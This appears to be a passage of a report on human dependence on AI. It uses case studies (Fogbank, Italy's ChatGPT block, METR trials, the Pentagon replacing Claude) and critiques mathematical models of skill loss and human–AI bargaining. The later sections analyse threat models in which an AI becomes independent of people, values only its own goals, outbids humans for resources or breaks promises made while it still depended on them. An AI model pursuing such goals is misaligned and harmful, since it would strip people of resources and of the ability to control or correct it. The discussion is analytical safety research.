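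This is a case of reversion, because NNSA recovered the ability to make Fogbank and went on using it. Recovery took about eight years, which supports the idea that rebuilding a skill after the experts have gone takes far longer than retraining people who are out of practice. But some of that time was spent on construction and waiting for money, so the figure doesn't show how long the relearning itself took. The Navy could wait because it still had the old warheads and could replace their ageing parts, whereas a hospital that lost an essential technique would have much less time.

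### Italy's block on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the block in late April. Two economists used the episode to study how much programmers relied on the chatbot. They compared activity in Italy with activity in other European countries on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code.

Kreitmeir and Raschky's first paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported that Italian output fell by around 50 per cent in the first two business days and then recovered. This figure covers only releases, which are versions of a program ready for other people to download, and only users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile. About 2.4 per cent of these users published a release on a typical day, and the block reduced that by about 1.2 percentage points. Their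 other activity did not change detectably, and neither did the activity of users who listed no organisation.

The economists later replaced this paper with a larger study of more than 36,000 users, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). The new study found no detectable change in overall output across the first four working days. But the chance that a user closed an "issue" (a bug report or request for changes) on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points, compared with an average of 1.4 per cent.

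Less experienced users seemed to do better without ChatGPT. They were about 10 per cent more likely to record some output in the first two business days, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been losing time to faulty code because they could not spot the errors, but say the chatbot may also have just distracted them. Their measure of experience was crude, since it counted anyone who opened a GitHub account in 2017 or later as less experienced.

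Programmers could still use AI during the block. GitHub Copilot, which completes code, remained available. Google searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped after the block began, as did the use of Tor, which hides a user's location. In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky thought that the time people spent on these workarounds probably explained the fall in releases. Many companies forbid such tools on their networks, so some programmers probably went without ChatGPT, but GitHub's records don't show which ones.

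Programmers who got around Italy's block on ChatGPT kept using it, and others used Copilot instead, so neither group went back to working without AI. ChatGPT had been public for only four months, which gave people little time to lose skills and companies little time to reorganise their work around it. The quick recovery in Italy is therefore weak evidence about what would happen to organisations that lost AI after using it for years.

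### Able but unwilling

By late 2025 some programmers were reluctant to give up AI even for part of their working week. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, discovered this when it tried to repeat an experiment. The first experiment, in early 2025, found that experienced developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI. For the new one, which began in August 2025, METR recruited 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. They listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

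This time AI appeared to speed up the work. The returning developers finished tasks an estimated 18 per cent faster with it, with a plausible range from 38 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower. The new recruits finished an estimated 4 per cent faster, with a range from 15 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower. But METR considers these results unreliable, because many of the developers and tasks that AI would have helped most were probably missing from the study.

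More developers than before declined to take part in METR's study because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50 per cent said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another finished none of the tasks for which METR did not allow AI.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off, but it believes the main reason was that developers now expected AI to save them more time. These expectations may be too high, since METR found in its earlier study that developers' estimates of the time they saved could be quite unreliable.

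This is evidence about the developers' willingness to work without AI. They had typically worked on open-source software for ten years, much of it before AI could write useful code, and someone who expects a task to take 20 hours by hand presumably still knows how to do it. METR did not test whether their unaided skills had declined. Its findings resemble lock-in by cost on a small scale. METR's hourly pay would have covered the extra time that unaided work took, but some developers still refused.

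### The Pentagon changes supplier

The US Department of Defense deliberately gave up Claude, Anthropic's AI system. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic had refused to remove Claude's restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the department designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, but an appeals court upheld the designation in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

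The removal took most of the year. By June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on its classified systems. On 11 September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that a "fast-tracked migration" of classified work was nearly complete. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) relays a BBC report of 5 October that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products, eight months after the designation.

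The department had meant to finish by the end of August, and 정 attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude. One was the Maven Smart System, a data platform run by Palantir that used Claude to sort and analyse intelligence. An organisation removing a model has to find every place where it uses that model, including inside products it buys from others. *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (TechNews, 2026) describes a memo in which the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to search their systems for Anthropic products and remove them by 1 September. TechNews says this was earlier than the Pentagon's own deadline, which conflicts with the end-of-August date, so it is unclear how late the department was.

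This was partner replacement, as when some aphids replaced *Buchnera* with a fungus. The department moved its work to other AI companies, mainly OpenAI and Google, and still depends on AI for the same functions. The episode shows that a very large organisation can leave a supplier within a year when rivals sell something similar. It does not show whether military analysts could do the work without AI, because the department did not ask them to. The completed migration also does not show that the new models do the job as well as Claude did.

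### When access stops suddenly

The Pentagon had months to find replacements, but customers may lose an AI system with little notice. In June 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Anthropic would disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers. The US government had imposed export controls on both, citing national security.

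Later that month, parts of the National Security Agency, which gathers electronic intelligence for the US government, lost access to Mythos 5 because of the supply-chain dispute. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, notes that the US and its closest intelligence allies were warning at the time that advanced AI could soon speed up both cyberattacks and cyberdefence.

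Interruptions like these could show how much organisations depend on AI, but only if somebody measures how much work they complete before, during and after. Researchers would also need to know who had switched to another model. The Italian study was able to use programmers in other countries for comparison, but when a company disables a model everywhere at once, all its users lose access. The closest comparison would then be with people who use a rival's model.

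### Preparing to do without

The Fogbank case provides the most detailed evidence on precautions, because NNSA recognised the danger in 2000 and planned for it. GAO describes what happened to each part of the plan.

| Precaution | What NNSA did |
|---|---|
| Open the new plant early enough to relearn the process | Opened it about a year late, which halved the time for relearning |
| Practise in the pilot plant during construction | Practised from 2000 to 2003, moved the money elsewhere, then resumed in 2004 but did less than planned |
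| Develop an alternative material | Dropped the idea in 2000 and returned to it in 2007, when production had already failed |

The plant opened late by almost exactly the length of the final delay, and the auditors concluded that NNSA might have avoided the delay and the extra cost if it had followed its plan. From the practice it did carry out, NNSA learned that certain techniques greatly affected the quality of the material. The auditors were judging a single programme, without a similar one that had followed its plan for comparison.

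NNSA had understandable reasons for neglecting its precautions. The pilot plant lost its funding to higher-priority work on other weapons. NNSA dropped the alternative material because it was confident it could make Fogbank again, and because the Navy preferred a material that had been through nuclear tests. Yet after problems with an earlier warhead, the agency had warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" was often wrong. The manager responsible for the W76 also had no authority over the plant's construction. GAO recommended that NNSA fund such precautions from the start and leave time in its schedules for unexpected problems.

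Keeping staff ready is expensive too. NNSA spent $24 million on a year of standby at Pantex, slightly more than it spent on fixing Fogbank production. The standby money paid for more than skills, but the expense suggests why an organisation might let an unused ability go. Even once Fogbank production was working, NNSA planned to finish certifying the alternative material as a backup.

Sometimes an organisation can reduce what it needs instead. NNSA had a similar problem with the B61 bomb. Tests showed that it could not reuse a critical material as planned, and it then failed to make a substitute. The tests followed requirements from the 1960s, one of which no longer matched how the military used the bomb. The military took about four years to say so and change the requirement, and NNSA could then use the original material. NNSA also recovered usable material from decommissioned bombs, and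 the government reduced the number of bombs to refurbish. NNSA finished on time, but it refurbished fewer than a third of the bombs it had planned, and each cost almost twice as much as planned.

The Pentagon tested other models before it had finished moving away from Claude. For a time it had two ways of doing the work, like a cell with working copies of a gene in both its nucleus and its chloroplasts. This kind of fallback protects against losing one supplier, but it would not help if a fault or a new law affected all the suppliers at once.

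*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists three things that people may keep after delegating work to AI: the right to make decisions, the option to replace the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. The Pentagon used the first two when it dropped Claude. But an organisation could have all three and still employ nobody who could do the work without AI. To find out, it would have to switch off every AI system for a while and have its staff complete a job, since problems can go unnoticed until late in the work, as when NNSA did not discover what was wrong with its Fogbank until it reached the final batches.

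## A mathematical model of irreversible dependence on AI

None of the experiments with people or organisations lasted long enough to show whether dependence on AI becomes permanent. *The enrichment paradox*, a March 2026 paper by Park, Kim and Han, approaches the question with a mathematical model. The idea comes from *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lost most of its genes while living inside aphids, which the paper compares to people losing abilities that AI supplies. The paper concludes that a society that delegated to AI for a decade would need centuries to recover, but its equations imply a much faster recovery if people stop delegating and can relearn at the speed the simulations assume.

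### Two equations

The model follows two quantities. H is human capability at some set of tasks, from 0 (none) to 1 (full competence). D is the share of those tasks that people delegate to AI, also from 0 to 1. The first equation gives the speed at which capability changes:

dH/dt = α × (H + ε) × (1 − H) × (1 − D) − β × H × D

The part before the minus sign represents learning. People learn only from tasks they still do themselves, so learning slows as D rises. They learn faster if they already know something and more slowly as they approach full competence. The part after the minus sign represents forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more.

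The second equation gives the speed at which delegation changes:

dD/dt = γ × (K − H) × D × (1 − D) + δ × D × (1 − D) × D̄

People delegate more when AI is better at the tasks than they are, and when other people are delegating. The factor D × (1 − D) keeps D between 0 and 1.

| Symbol | Meaning | Usual value in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| α | Speed of learning | 0.05 |
| β | Speed of forgetting | 0.03 |
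| ε | Ability to learn from nothing, for example through schools or manuals | 0.01 |
| K | Capability of AI, on the same scale as H | Varies |
| γ | How strongly people respond to the gap between AI and themselves | 0.5 |
| δ | Strength of social pressure | 0.5 |
| D̄ | Average delegation among everyone (equal to D if all behave alike) | Varies |

Suppose H is 0.8 and people delegate a tenth of their tasks. In one time step, learning adds about 0.007 to their capability and forgetting removes about 0.002, so they improve. If they delegate half of their tasks, learning adds only 0.004 and forgetting removes 0.012, so they get worse.

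K does not appear in the first equation, so in this model better AI reduces human skill only by leading people to delegate more.

### Autonomy, dependence and the boundary between them

The model has two states that can sustain themselves. In the autonomous state, people have full capability and delegate nothing (H = 1, D = 0). In the dependent state, they have no capability and delegate everything (H = 0, D = 1).

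The dependent state is always stable, meaning that the model returns to it after a small disturbance. People who can do nothing have every reason to delegate, and they never learn because they delegate everything. The autonomous state is stable only while K is below 1, because fully competent people then outperform the AI and a few who try delegating will give it up. While both states are stable, a society ends up in one or the other depending on where it starts.

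To see what happens as AI improves, Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 steps, with some random variation, and repeated this 50 times for each value of K. The simulated people began with H near 0.8 and D near 0.1.

| AI capability (K) | Human capability at the end (H) |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.594 |
| 0.90 | 0.162 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 |

Capability fell most steeply when K was about 0.85, which the paper calls the critical threshold. The paper's title refers to a 1971 result in ecology, when the biologist Rosenzweig showed that giving prey more food can destabilise the populations of both prey and predators. In this model, better AI is the improvement that causes trouble.

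The equations alone contain no threshold at 0.85, because autonomy stays stable until K reaches 1. Park and colleagues explain the earlier collapse by chance variation, which pushes simulated people across the boundary into dependence. The starting point also matters. With the values in the first table, delegation falls only if H is greater than K + D. At K = 0.9, a society that delegates a tenth of its tasks would need a capability above 1, which is impossible, so it becomes dependent even without chance variation. A society that starts with H at 0.95 and D at 0.02 only needs a capability above 0.92, so it stays autonomous with the same AI.

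The threshold therefore depends on people's habits when capable AI arrives. It also depends on a setting called scope, the share of tasks that AI can do. Scope is 0.7 in the simulations but appears in neither printed equation. When Park and colleagues varied their settings one at a time, the threshold ranged from about 0.82 to 0.92.

### Forced practice

Park and colleagues then required their simulated people to do a fixed share of tasks without AI, with K at 0.9.

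| Tasks done without AI | Human capability at the end (H) |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

The researchers emphasise that the 20 per cent rule, equivalent to one working day a week, preserves 92 per cent more capability than no rule. This is correct, but people who followed the rule still fell from near 0.8 to 0.305, losing more than half of their ability. Of the rules tested, only the 40 per cent rule kept H above 0.5, the level the researchers treat as resilient.

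AI failures had a similar effect in the simulations. H ended at 0.127 with perfectly reliable AI and at 0.346 when the AI was unavailable a quarter of the time. Park and colleagues call this antifragility, the writer Nassim Taleb's term for things that benefit from disorder. The benefit arises because outages force people to practice, and the equations leave out any harm from outages. Scheduled practice would provide the same benefit without that harm.

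### What happens when people stop delegating

The claim of irreversibility depends on the learning part of the first equation. When H is close to zero, people learn very slowly because they have almost nothing to build on. Park and colleagues give the recovery timescale as 1/(αε), which is 100/α when ε is 0.01. With α at 0.05, they estimate that a society starting from nothing would need about 2,000 time units to reach H = 0.5, even if it removed AI completely.

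Their equation gives a different answer. If D is zero, forgetting disappears and the first equation becomes

dH/dt = α × (H + ε) × (1 − H)

Solving this for the time it takes to climb from H = 0 to H = 0.5 gives

time = ln[(0.5 + ε) / (0.5 × ε)] / [α × (1 + ε)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. With ε at 0.01, the fraction inside the logarithm is 102 and the time is about 4.6/α. With α at 0.05, that is 92 time units, less than a twentieth of the 2,000 in the paper.

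The two answers differ because 1/(αε) assumes that people keep learning as slowly as they did at the start. In the model, each bit of regained ability makes the next bit easier to learn, so recovery accelerates.

| Time since people stopped using AI | H according to the equation | H if learning never sped up |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 40 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 60 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| 80 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
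| 100 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| 120 | 0.81 | 0.06 |

A test elsewhere in the same paper is consistent with the faster recovery. Park and colleagues found that recovery took 77.8 time units when ε was 0.01 and 28.0 when it was 0.25. If recovery time were proportional to 1/ε, this 25-fold increase in ε would have cut recovery time by a factor of 25, but it fell by a factor of only 2.8. Both times closely match the solution above if recovery starts from H = 0.01 instead of zero.

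The claim about a decade and centuries fails in the same way. Suppose each time unit is a month and fully competent people delegate everything to AI for ten years. Forgetting reduces their capability to about 0.03. If they then stop using AI, they return to half of full capability in a little over five years.

In the model, people who retain even 1 per cent of an ability can rebuild it, and would reach the halfway point in a time of about 4.6/α even if ε were zero. *Buchnera* cannot recover its deleted genes in this way, so the equations describe a more recoverable loss than the one that inspired them.

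### Why the model still produces lock-in

In the model, lock-in comes mainly from continued delegation. If people delegate everything, they learn nothing, however large ε is. Under the second equation, delegation keeps rising as long as AI is better than they are. The model doesn't allow people to notice this trend and decide to stop delegating.

If a rule held delegation at a fixed level below 1, capability would settle at the same value however low it had fallen. With the usual values of α and β, H would settle at about 0.75 if people delegated 30 per cent of their tasks, about 0.41 if they delegated half, and about 0.02 if they delegated 70 per cent. Moderate practice rules are therefore disappointing in this model, because most capability is lost well before people delegate everything.

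A similar model in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) supports this reading. It uses different equations for learning and forgetting, and lets people adjust how much they delegate according to whether they or the AI perform better. Huang and Vishnoi prove that skill has a single stable level if delegation is fixed, but can have two, one high and one low, if delegation responds to performance. In the second case, better AI widens the range of starting points that lead to low skill. Beginners can end up there after much less delegation than it would take for experts, so early practice could make a lasting difference.

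Reversing dependence could still be very hard. In the example with α at 0.05, people have less than a tenth of full capability for about the first 50 of the 92 time units. Somebody would have to tolerate bad work, or none, during that time. That burden, or the length of the wait, could lock people into dependence even though their ability would eventually return.

Recovery could also be slow if α is small. Park and colleagues fitted the first equation to school mathematics scores and estimated α at 0.013 (plausible range 0.008 to 0.038). They do not state the unit of time, but if it is a year, rising from zero to halfway would take about 350 years (roughly 120 to 570).

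That estimate cannot describe ordinary teaching, though, because the average 15-year-old in 2003 had reached an H of about 0.64 on the model's scale after about ten years of school. Children can do this because their teachers already know mathematics. A society that had lost a skill might have no such teachers, so the estimate does not establish how long that society would take to relearn it.

### When AI is at least as good as people

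Once K reaches 1, the autonomous state is no longer stable. H cannot exceed 1, so even fully competent people have no advantage over the AI that would make them stop delegating. A society that delegates a few tasks then drifts to full dependence.

To estimate K for real systems, Park and colleagues divided each AI model's score on four tests by the score of human experts. The tests covered academic knowledge, short programming problems, medical licensing questions and the bar exam. They capped each ratio at 1 and took the average, which was 0.57 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5, 0.86 for GPT-4 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1, from April 2025.

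Newer models score above human experts on some of these tests. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model scored 91.8 per cent on the academic test, MMLU, in late 2024, compared with an estimated 89.8 per cent for experts. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer publish MMLU scores. On medical licensing questions, *From Small to Large* (2026) gives a best score of 94.7 per cent, compared with the 87 per cent that Park and colleagues use for human experts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. By Park and colleagues' method, K is now 1 on the academic and medical tests, and would be higher if it were not capped.

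K is lower for work that depends on judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's tests of recent models, including some tasks with no answer that a computer could check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A single value of K for "AI" hides this difference. With a separate K for each kind of work, the mathematical model would predict that people lose the skills AI has mastered while they can still keep others.

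Park and colleagues used a version of the model with two skills to test the argument that AI frees people to become better at something else. People's total capability rose slightly when AI could do only one of the skills and they spent all the time they saved on the other, but they lost both skills when AI could do both.

In the model, a fixed limit on delegation would still preserve skill if K were above 1, because K does not appear in the first equation. But people would give up more by keeping to the limit as AI improved. Some of the programmers METR recruited were already unwilling to do half of their tasks without AI.

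### How well the data support the model

Park and colleagues estimated the speed of forgetting from four sets of studies, on students, doctors, people who use satellite navigation, and pilots. For each, they took one figure for the decline and one for the time it took:

β = −ln(1 − decline) / time

For example, a 17 per cent decline over four sessions gives a β of 0.047 per session. Any decline will give some value of β, so these calculations cannot show that the equation is right. The researchers acknowledge this but argue that the same equation can describe all four cases.

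The declines are also doubtful measures of forgetting. The Turkish students behind the 17 per cent figure may have learned less, and the Polish doctors had also become busier. The researchers inferred a 30 per cent decline in navigation from a correlation between GPS use and poorer spatial memory, but a correlation measures how closely two things go together and cannot give the size of a loss.

They treated a 38 per cent failure rate among pilots as a 38 per cent loss of ability. Suppose the pass mark on a test is 70 and every pilot used to score between 71 and 80. If all of them became 5 points worse, about half would fail, although each had lost only a small part of their skill. If the pass mark were low, pilots could lose much of their skill and still pass.

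In all four cases, Park and colleagues set α at 1 instead of measuring it. The data therefore provide no estimate of how quickly people relearn, and the claim of irreversibility depends on that rate.

Their larger test uses PISA, the OECD's international assessment of 15-year-olds. They fitted the first equation to 102 mathematics results from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet use as a stand-in for delegation. The equation accounted for 94.6 per cent of the variation in scores and had fewer adjustable numbers than the alternatives they tried. Some of this close fit probably reflects lasting differences between countries, which any model that starts from each country's actual scores would reproduce.

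Internet use is a poor measure of delegation to AI, and the data end in the year ChatGPT appeared. More importantly, the researchers treated internet use as a given in the first equation and did not use the second. The threshold and the two stable states arise only when the two equations interact, so even a perfect fit would not be evidence for them.

Many other things could have lowered the scores. Park and colleagues point out that the OECD average was already falling before the COVID-19 pandemic, from 500 in 2003 to 489 in 2018. But it fell another 17 points in the next four years, more than half of the total decline. They accept that the data cannot establish a cause.

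The latest results do not resolve this. OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* reports that average mathematics scores fell by another 9 points between 2022 and 2025, to 463, while science scores did not change. Students from better-off families lost 14 points in mathematics, while those from poorer families had no clear decline. Education International's *New PISA report reveals decline in student performance amid chronic teacher shortage* (2026) attributes the decline to excessive use of AI, a lack of teachers and shorter attention spans. Students who said they did not use AI to draft writing assignments did better than those who said they did, according to OECD (2026), but weaker students may be more likely to ask for such help.

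Park and colleagues concede that current evidence supports their rates of decay but not the threshold or the existence of two stable states. They call the threshold "a model-derived hypothesis" and propose two ways to test it. Researchers could check whether human ability drops suddenly, instead of gradually, as AI improves. They could also take AI away from heavy users and measure how long their skills take to return, which would provide the missing estimate of α.

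## What AI needs from humans, and for how long

*The enrichment paradox* and similar models describe how people come to need AI. In an obligate mutualism, each species needs the other, as aphids and *Buchnera* do. At present, AI needs people far more than people need AI. Humanity did without AI until recently, but no AI system would keep running for long if everybody disappeared. Most of the worry about dependence concerns a future in which people need AI more than it needs them.

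### What people still supply

AI runs on chips, and making them takes skilled people. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) notes that the most advanced chip factories cost tens of billions of dollars and rely on expertise that is hard to replicate. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, such a factory usually takes three to five years to build. The report estimates that the largest AI training runs in 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts of power, enough for millions of American homes.

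People also build the data centres. *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch* (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026) reports that this work is pushing up wages in the skilled trades. People prepare training data too, as *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025) describes. AI companies also need legal permission, which governments can withdraw. For example, export controls forced Anthropic to disable two models.

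The need for people is shrinking fastest in AI research. Clark (2026) writes in *Automating AI Research* that AI systems already do a major part of this work, and that researchers increasingly use them to test and check code as well as write it.

In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra suggests measuring how much AI still needs people by asking how far an industry's output would fall if people stopped doing any of the work. So far, output in every major industry would fall by 100 per cent. Modern farm machinery multiplies what a farmer can grow, but it grows nothing if nobody operates it. Cotra thought in 2026 that AI research was close to the point where AI could make some progress alone, and might have passed it. She expected the production of chips, power and machines to reach that point later.

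Cotra calls AI "self-sufficient" if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human had died. It would need robots to maintain power stations, mine quartz, turn it into chips and repair other robots. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the writer Timothy B. Lee debate how soon AI could become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's middle estimate is 50 years. He sees less than a 10 per cent chance of it happening in the next 20 years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

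Much of their disagreement is about robots and unwritten knowledge. Lee doubts that humanoid robots will soon be cheap, durable and easy to repair, and expects people to keep doing the last few per cent of many jobs, including in mines and on telephone poles. He also suspects that if everyone in the chip industry vanished, leaving only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. The makers of Fogbank had a similar problem on a much smaller scale. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

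Cotra guesses that sustaining AI now takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. Nobody has counted them, and Cotra would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track how the number changes.

### What a bargain guarantees

Mohseni uses a mathematical model of bargaining to test the hope that mutual need will keep humans and AI on good terms. The model depends on the distinction between how well off people were before AI existed, which he calls their baseline, and how well off they would be if they and the AI stopped cooperating now, which is their disagreement point.

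Suppose a fisherman catches ten fish a day until a trawler arrives. If the two cannot agree on how to share the water, he will catch only four, so he would accept an agreement that gave him five. The agreement is peaceful, and both sides prefer it to no agreement, but he is worse off than if the trawler had never come. Bargaining protects people only from falling below their disagreement point, which here is four fish, whereas a mutualism has to leave them above their baseline, which here is ten.

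In the model, people and AI divide a fixed stock of resources such as land and energy. People get a share x, and the AI gets the rest. Three quantities determine whether both can gain.

- θ (theta) is the AI's independence, the fraction of its productivity that it would keep without human help. It is 0 if the AI can do nothing alone and 1 if it doesn't need people at all.
- x̄ is the share of resources that people must receive to keep human labour and institutions working.
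- x_h is the share that would leave people exactly as well off as before AI.

In the model, the AI's goal is whatever outcome its behaviour reliably promotes, whether or not the AI has an inner life. Its capability, κ (kappa), is how much of that outcome it produces from each unit of resources.

### When exchange can benefit both sides

Consider an AI that gives people resources only because it gets something in return. If people receive enough to keep working, it produces κ × (1 − x). If it takes everything and works alone, it produces κ × θ. It gains from cooperating only if 1 − x is greater than θ, so it will never give people more than 1 − θ. People, for their part, must receive at least x̄ to keep working and more than x_h to be better off than before. Both sides can therefore gain only if

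θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

Mohseni measures human well-being as 1 − e^(−s × x), where x is the share of resources people hold and s is how productive those resources are in human hands. Before AI, people held all the resources (x = 1) and s was 1, so their well-being was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. They reach that level again when s × x = 1, so the share they need, x_h, is 1/s.

Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive and x̄ is 0.1. People then need a quarter of the resources to be as well off as before, and exchange fails once θ reaches 0.75.

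| AI's independence (θ) | Most it would give people | Human well-being at that share (0.63 before AI) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

The condition depends on how much difference people make, not on how capable the AI is. An AI that is a hundred times more capable produces a hundred times more with human help, but also a hundred times more without it. The economics writer Noah Smith uses comparative advantage to argue that people may keep well-paid work even if AI is better at everything, because the supply of AI is limited. Mohseni accepts that people would then still add something, but replies that what they add must be worth more than the share they need.

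People also may not get a good agreement even when the condition shows that one exists. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, it will give people just enough to keep them working or to match their disagreement point, whichever is higher. In the example, a tenth is enough to keep people working, which gives them well-being of 0.33. They would accept this if they would lose half of what they had before AI when bargaining failed, even if the AI could do nothing without them. Mohseni tried more than 16,000 combinations of values for the model's quantities. A mutually beneficial agreement was possible in 62 per cent of them, but bargaining produced one in only 37 per cent. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose and are not probabilities.

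People also lose bargaining power if they can replace one another. Electricians who build data centres can ask for more while they are scarce, but if several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, they will undercut each other until each gets no more than it would have without a deal. Control over something AI cannot get elsewhere, such as advanced chips, would therefore protect whoever holds it, but not necessarily anyone else.

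Even if the AI no longer needed people, they might still be able to damage it if bargaining failed. In the example, to deter a fully independent AI, people would have to be able to destroy more than a quarter of what it could produce with all the resources. This would be deterrence, not mutualism, because the AI would do better if people did not exist.

### How much the AI would have to care

Once θ reaches 1, an AI gives people resources without being threatened only if it places some value on their well-being. Mohseni calls this weight α (alpha). At 0 the AI values only its own goal, and at 1 it values only human well-being. For people to be better off than before AI, α must be greater than

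κ × x_h / (κ × x_h + 0.63)

With x_h still at a quarter, this gives the following minimum values.

| AI's capability (κ) | Minimum weight on human well-being (α) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 |

The requirement rises because a more capable AI gives up more of its goal when it leaves resources to people. When κ is 10, leaving people a quarter of the resources means the AI gives up 2.5 units of its goal and people gain 0.63 units of well-being, so it must value a unit of their well-being about four times as much as a unit of its goal. When κ is 100, it must value a unit of their well-being about 40 times as much.

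The exact figures mean little because they depend on the units used to measure each side's gains. The rise towards 1 depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals, which is that as AI becomes more capable, extra resources become ever more valuable to it relative to their value to people. He tested the effect of this premise in cases where the AI was nearly independent, had strong bargaining power and could make failed bargaining very harmful to people. The median α required was 0.98 with the premise and 0.51 without it.

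Mohseni also assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it will become more independent and gain bargaining power, and people will become less able to harm it. The model shows what would follow from these changes but gives no reason to expect them by any particular date. Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about the first change, AI becoming more independent.

### Horses and tractors

One objection is that weak partners often survive. Mitochondria persist inside cells that control them, and farm animals are far more numerous than their wild relatives. Mohseni replies that such partners last because the stronger side still needs them, or because it controls their reproduction and keeps them on its own terms. A partner the stronger side no longer needs can disappear, as the mitochondria of *Monocercomonoides* did.

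American horses and mules also lost their main job when machines replaced them. Cowboy Way's *Horse and Mule Population In The USA* puts their number at over 25 million in 1920 and just over 3 million in 1960. *Reshaping the Landscape* estimates that farm horses and mules ate the output of about 22 per cent of harvested cropland between 1880 and 1920. Once people had tractors, they could use that land for other things, and the animals could not stop them.

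The number of horses later recovered. Kilby's *The demographics of the U.S. equine population* (2007) puts the total at about ten million after decades of growth. Horses still do some practical work, but Farmer Mac's *Pasture Prime* notes that people also keep them for pleasure. In Mohseni's terms, they now survive partly through care instead of exchange. This is somewhat reassuring, but owners still decide how many horses there are and how they live.

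The comparison with horses is limited because horses did not build tractors, own the fields or decide how many foals to have, while people control the equivalents for now. The horse numbers show what can happen to a powerless partner when it stops being useful, but not that people will lose their power.

### Cheap to keep, left alone or protected by law

Economic growth might so reduce the share of resources needed to support people that even an AI that cared only slightly about them would do it. Horses, by comparison, needed more than a fifth of the cropland. The model partly supports this objection. If κ rises from 10 to 100 but the resources people hold also become ten times as productive, people need only a fortieth of the total and the minimum α stays at 0.80. Mohseni doubts that human needs can shrink indefinitely, because people will always need some land, food and energy. He adds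 that an AI that cares nothing for people has no reason to give up even a small amount of resources for them.

An independent AI might also leave people alone. The mutualism would end, but Mohseni agrees that people would keep what they had before AI. This requires that the AI not want the resources people use. If it did, it could harm people without attacking them, by outbidding them for land and energy.

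Others hope that the law will protect people. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that people could live on income from property as long as humans and AI obey the same laws. Existing laws protect people with little bargaining power, such as small children, but other people enforce them. Mohseni argues that if humans had lost all leverage, the enforcer would have to be another AI, whose attitude to people would matter, or a constraint built into the AI, which is a form of alignment. If AI instead remains a tool, protection would depend on the people who control it, which is close to Davidson's concern about a small group holding power.

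The terms may also be hard to settle in advance. An AI that still needs people could promise to treat them well later, but once independent it would have no reason to keep its promise. People who foresee this might stop its development even if both sides would have gained from continuing. Mohseni therefore recommends setting up ways to enforce such promises while people can still stop development.

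### An evolutionary model of coexistence

AI might come to benefit people without bargaining if helpful systems spread faster than unhelpful ones. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues informally that competition would instead favour selfish systems. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to work out when each outcome would occur.

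They consider families of AI systems that share the same software and infrastructure. Some copies in each family spend part of their resources on helping people, and the others spend everything on making more copies. Helping is normally a disadvantage. Even if it makes people richer and better able to support AI, the unhelpful families benefit just as much.

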